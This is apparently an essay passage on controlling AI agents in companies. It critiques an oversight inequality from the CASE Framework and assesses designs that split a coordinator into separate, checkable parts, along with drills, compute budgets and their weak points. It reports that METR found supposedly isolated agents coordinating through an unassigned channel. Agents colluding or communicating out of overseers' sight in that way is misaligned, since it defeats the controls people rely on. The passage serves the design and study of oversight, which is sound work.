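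*The CASE Framework* (2026), a proposal for controlling AI agents in companies, uses Ashby's law of requisite variety to argue that unaided human oversight fails "mathematically, not managerially", since human capacity can't grow with the number of agents. It offers an inequality as the condition for effective oversight, including the power to override that Article 14 requires:

H(O) ≥ H(A) − H(A | O)

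H(A) is the variety of the agents' behaviour, H(O) is the variety of the overseer's, and H(A | O) is the variety left in the agents' behaviour once the overseer's is known. Under the standard definitions, this inequality always holds, because the right-hand side measures how much O reveals about A, which can't exceed the variety of O. For example, an overseer who always presses "approve" has zero variety and reveals nothing about the agents, so both sides are zero and the condition is met. The inequality becomes a real requirement only if the company replaces the last term with a fixed limit on how much unregulated behaviour it will accept.

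The practical advice in *The CASE Framework* doesn't depend on the formula. Each team would supervise its own agents within limits the company sets, and the company would measure how well this oversight works, for example through drills in which people have to override an agent. These drills are planted-fault tests for the human supervisor. Airport inspectors have similar tests for the same reason, since someone who watches thousands of harmless bags can easily stop paying attention.

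### Splitting the coordinator

If nobody can reliably check a powerful coordinator, designers can try to avoid building one. The researcher Eric Drexler's open agency model (2023) would use separate AI systems to draw up plans, criticise them and carry them out, while people choose among the plans. No single system would need both a long-term goal and the means to pursue it.

A more detailed version appears in *Honest Agency Through Decomposed Coordination*, an unsigned essay on the Delegation Risk Framework website. It divides the coordinator's work into seven tasks: breaking up the job, ranking the pieces, allotting resources, assigning pieces to components, combining the outputs, handling failures and tracking progress. Each task would use the simplest technology that works, such as a lookup table for assigning pieces. Old, weak models would handle long-term strategy, and newer ones would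 receive only the piece they are working on.

Much of this is sensible. The essay suggests handling failures with a finite state machine, which engineers could check in every state. It also suggests a fixed budget for computing time, which persuasion can't change, along with planted faults and a permanent log of decisions. But the essay describes a design and reports no experiment, so there is no measurement of how much the division would improve safety or reduce useful work.

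Several of the essay's safeguards have problems described above. In its main diagram, work passes through four handovers between the first task and the combined output. If each handover preserved 90% of the original intent, 66% would remain at the end. The essay also proposes that several coordinators plan independently and call a person if they disagree, but this works less well when models make the same mistakes. Finally, it would keep coordinators from seeing raw reasoning. In its example, a coordinator learns only that a component succeeded with a confidence of 0.8, but a component that was confidently wrong would send the same message.

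The parts may not stay separate either. In August 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported that supposedly isolated AI agents had coordinated through a channel nobody had assigned to them.

Even if the parts are perfectly separated, something has to combine their decisions. Suppose one part ranks a report first because it is due tonight, and another gives most of the computing time to a different job because that job makes the best use of it. Each decision follows its own rules and passes its own check, but the report will be late. Only a component that receives both decisions can detect the conflict, and with more parts it has more combinations to examine. The division works best when the parts have little effect on each other, as with the subsystems below.

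How much this objection matters depends on what is being combined. If three planners vote on whether to proceed, counting the votes takes a few lines of code that anyone can check. The essay suggests combining outputs with statistical methods and verification, which would suit a set of numerical forecasts but not a diagnosis, a drug recommendation and a list of allergies, because whoever combines those has to understand all three. Drexler leaves the choice among plans to people, who have to judge how the parts fit together, often from summaries.

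Testing the parts one at a time would miss such conflicts. Testers would have to insert pairs of decisions that are each acceptable alone but conflict with each other, and count how often the component that combines them flags the conflict.
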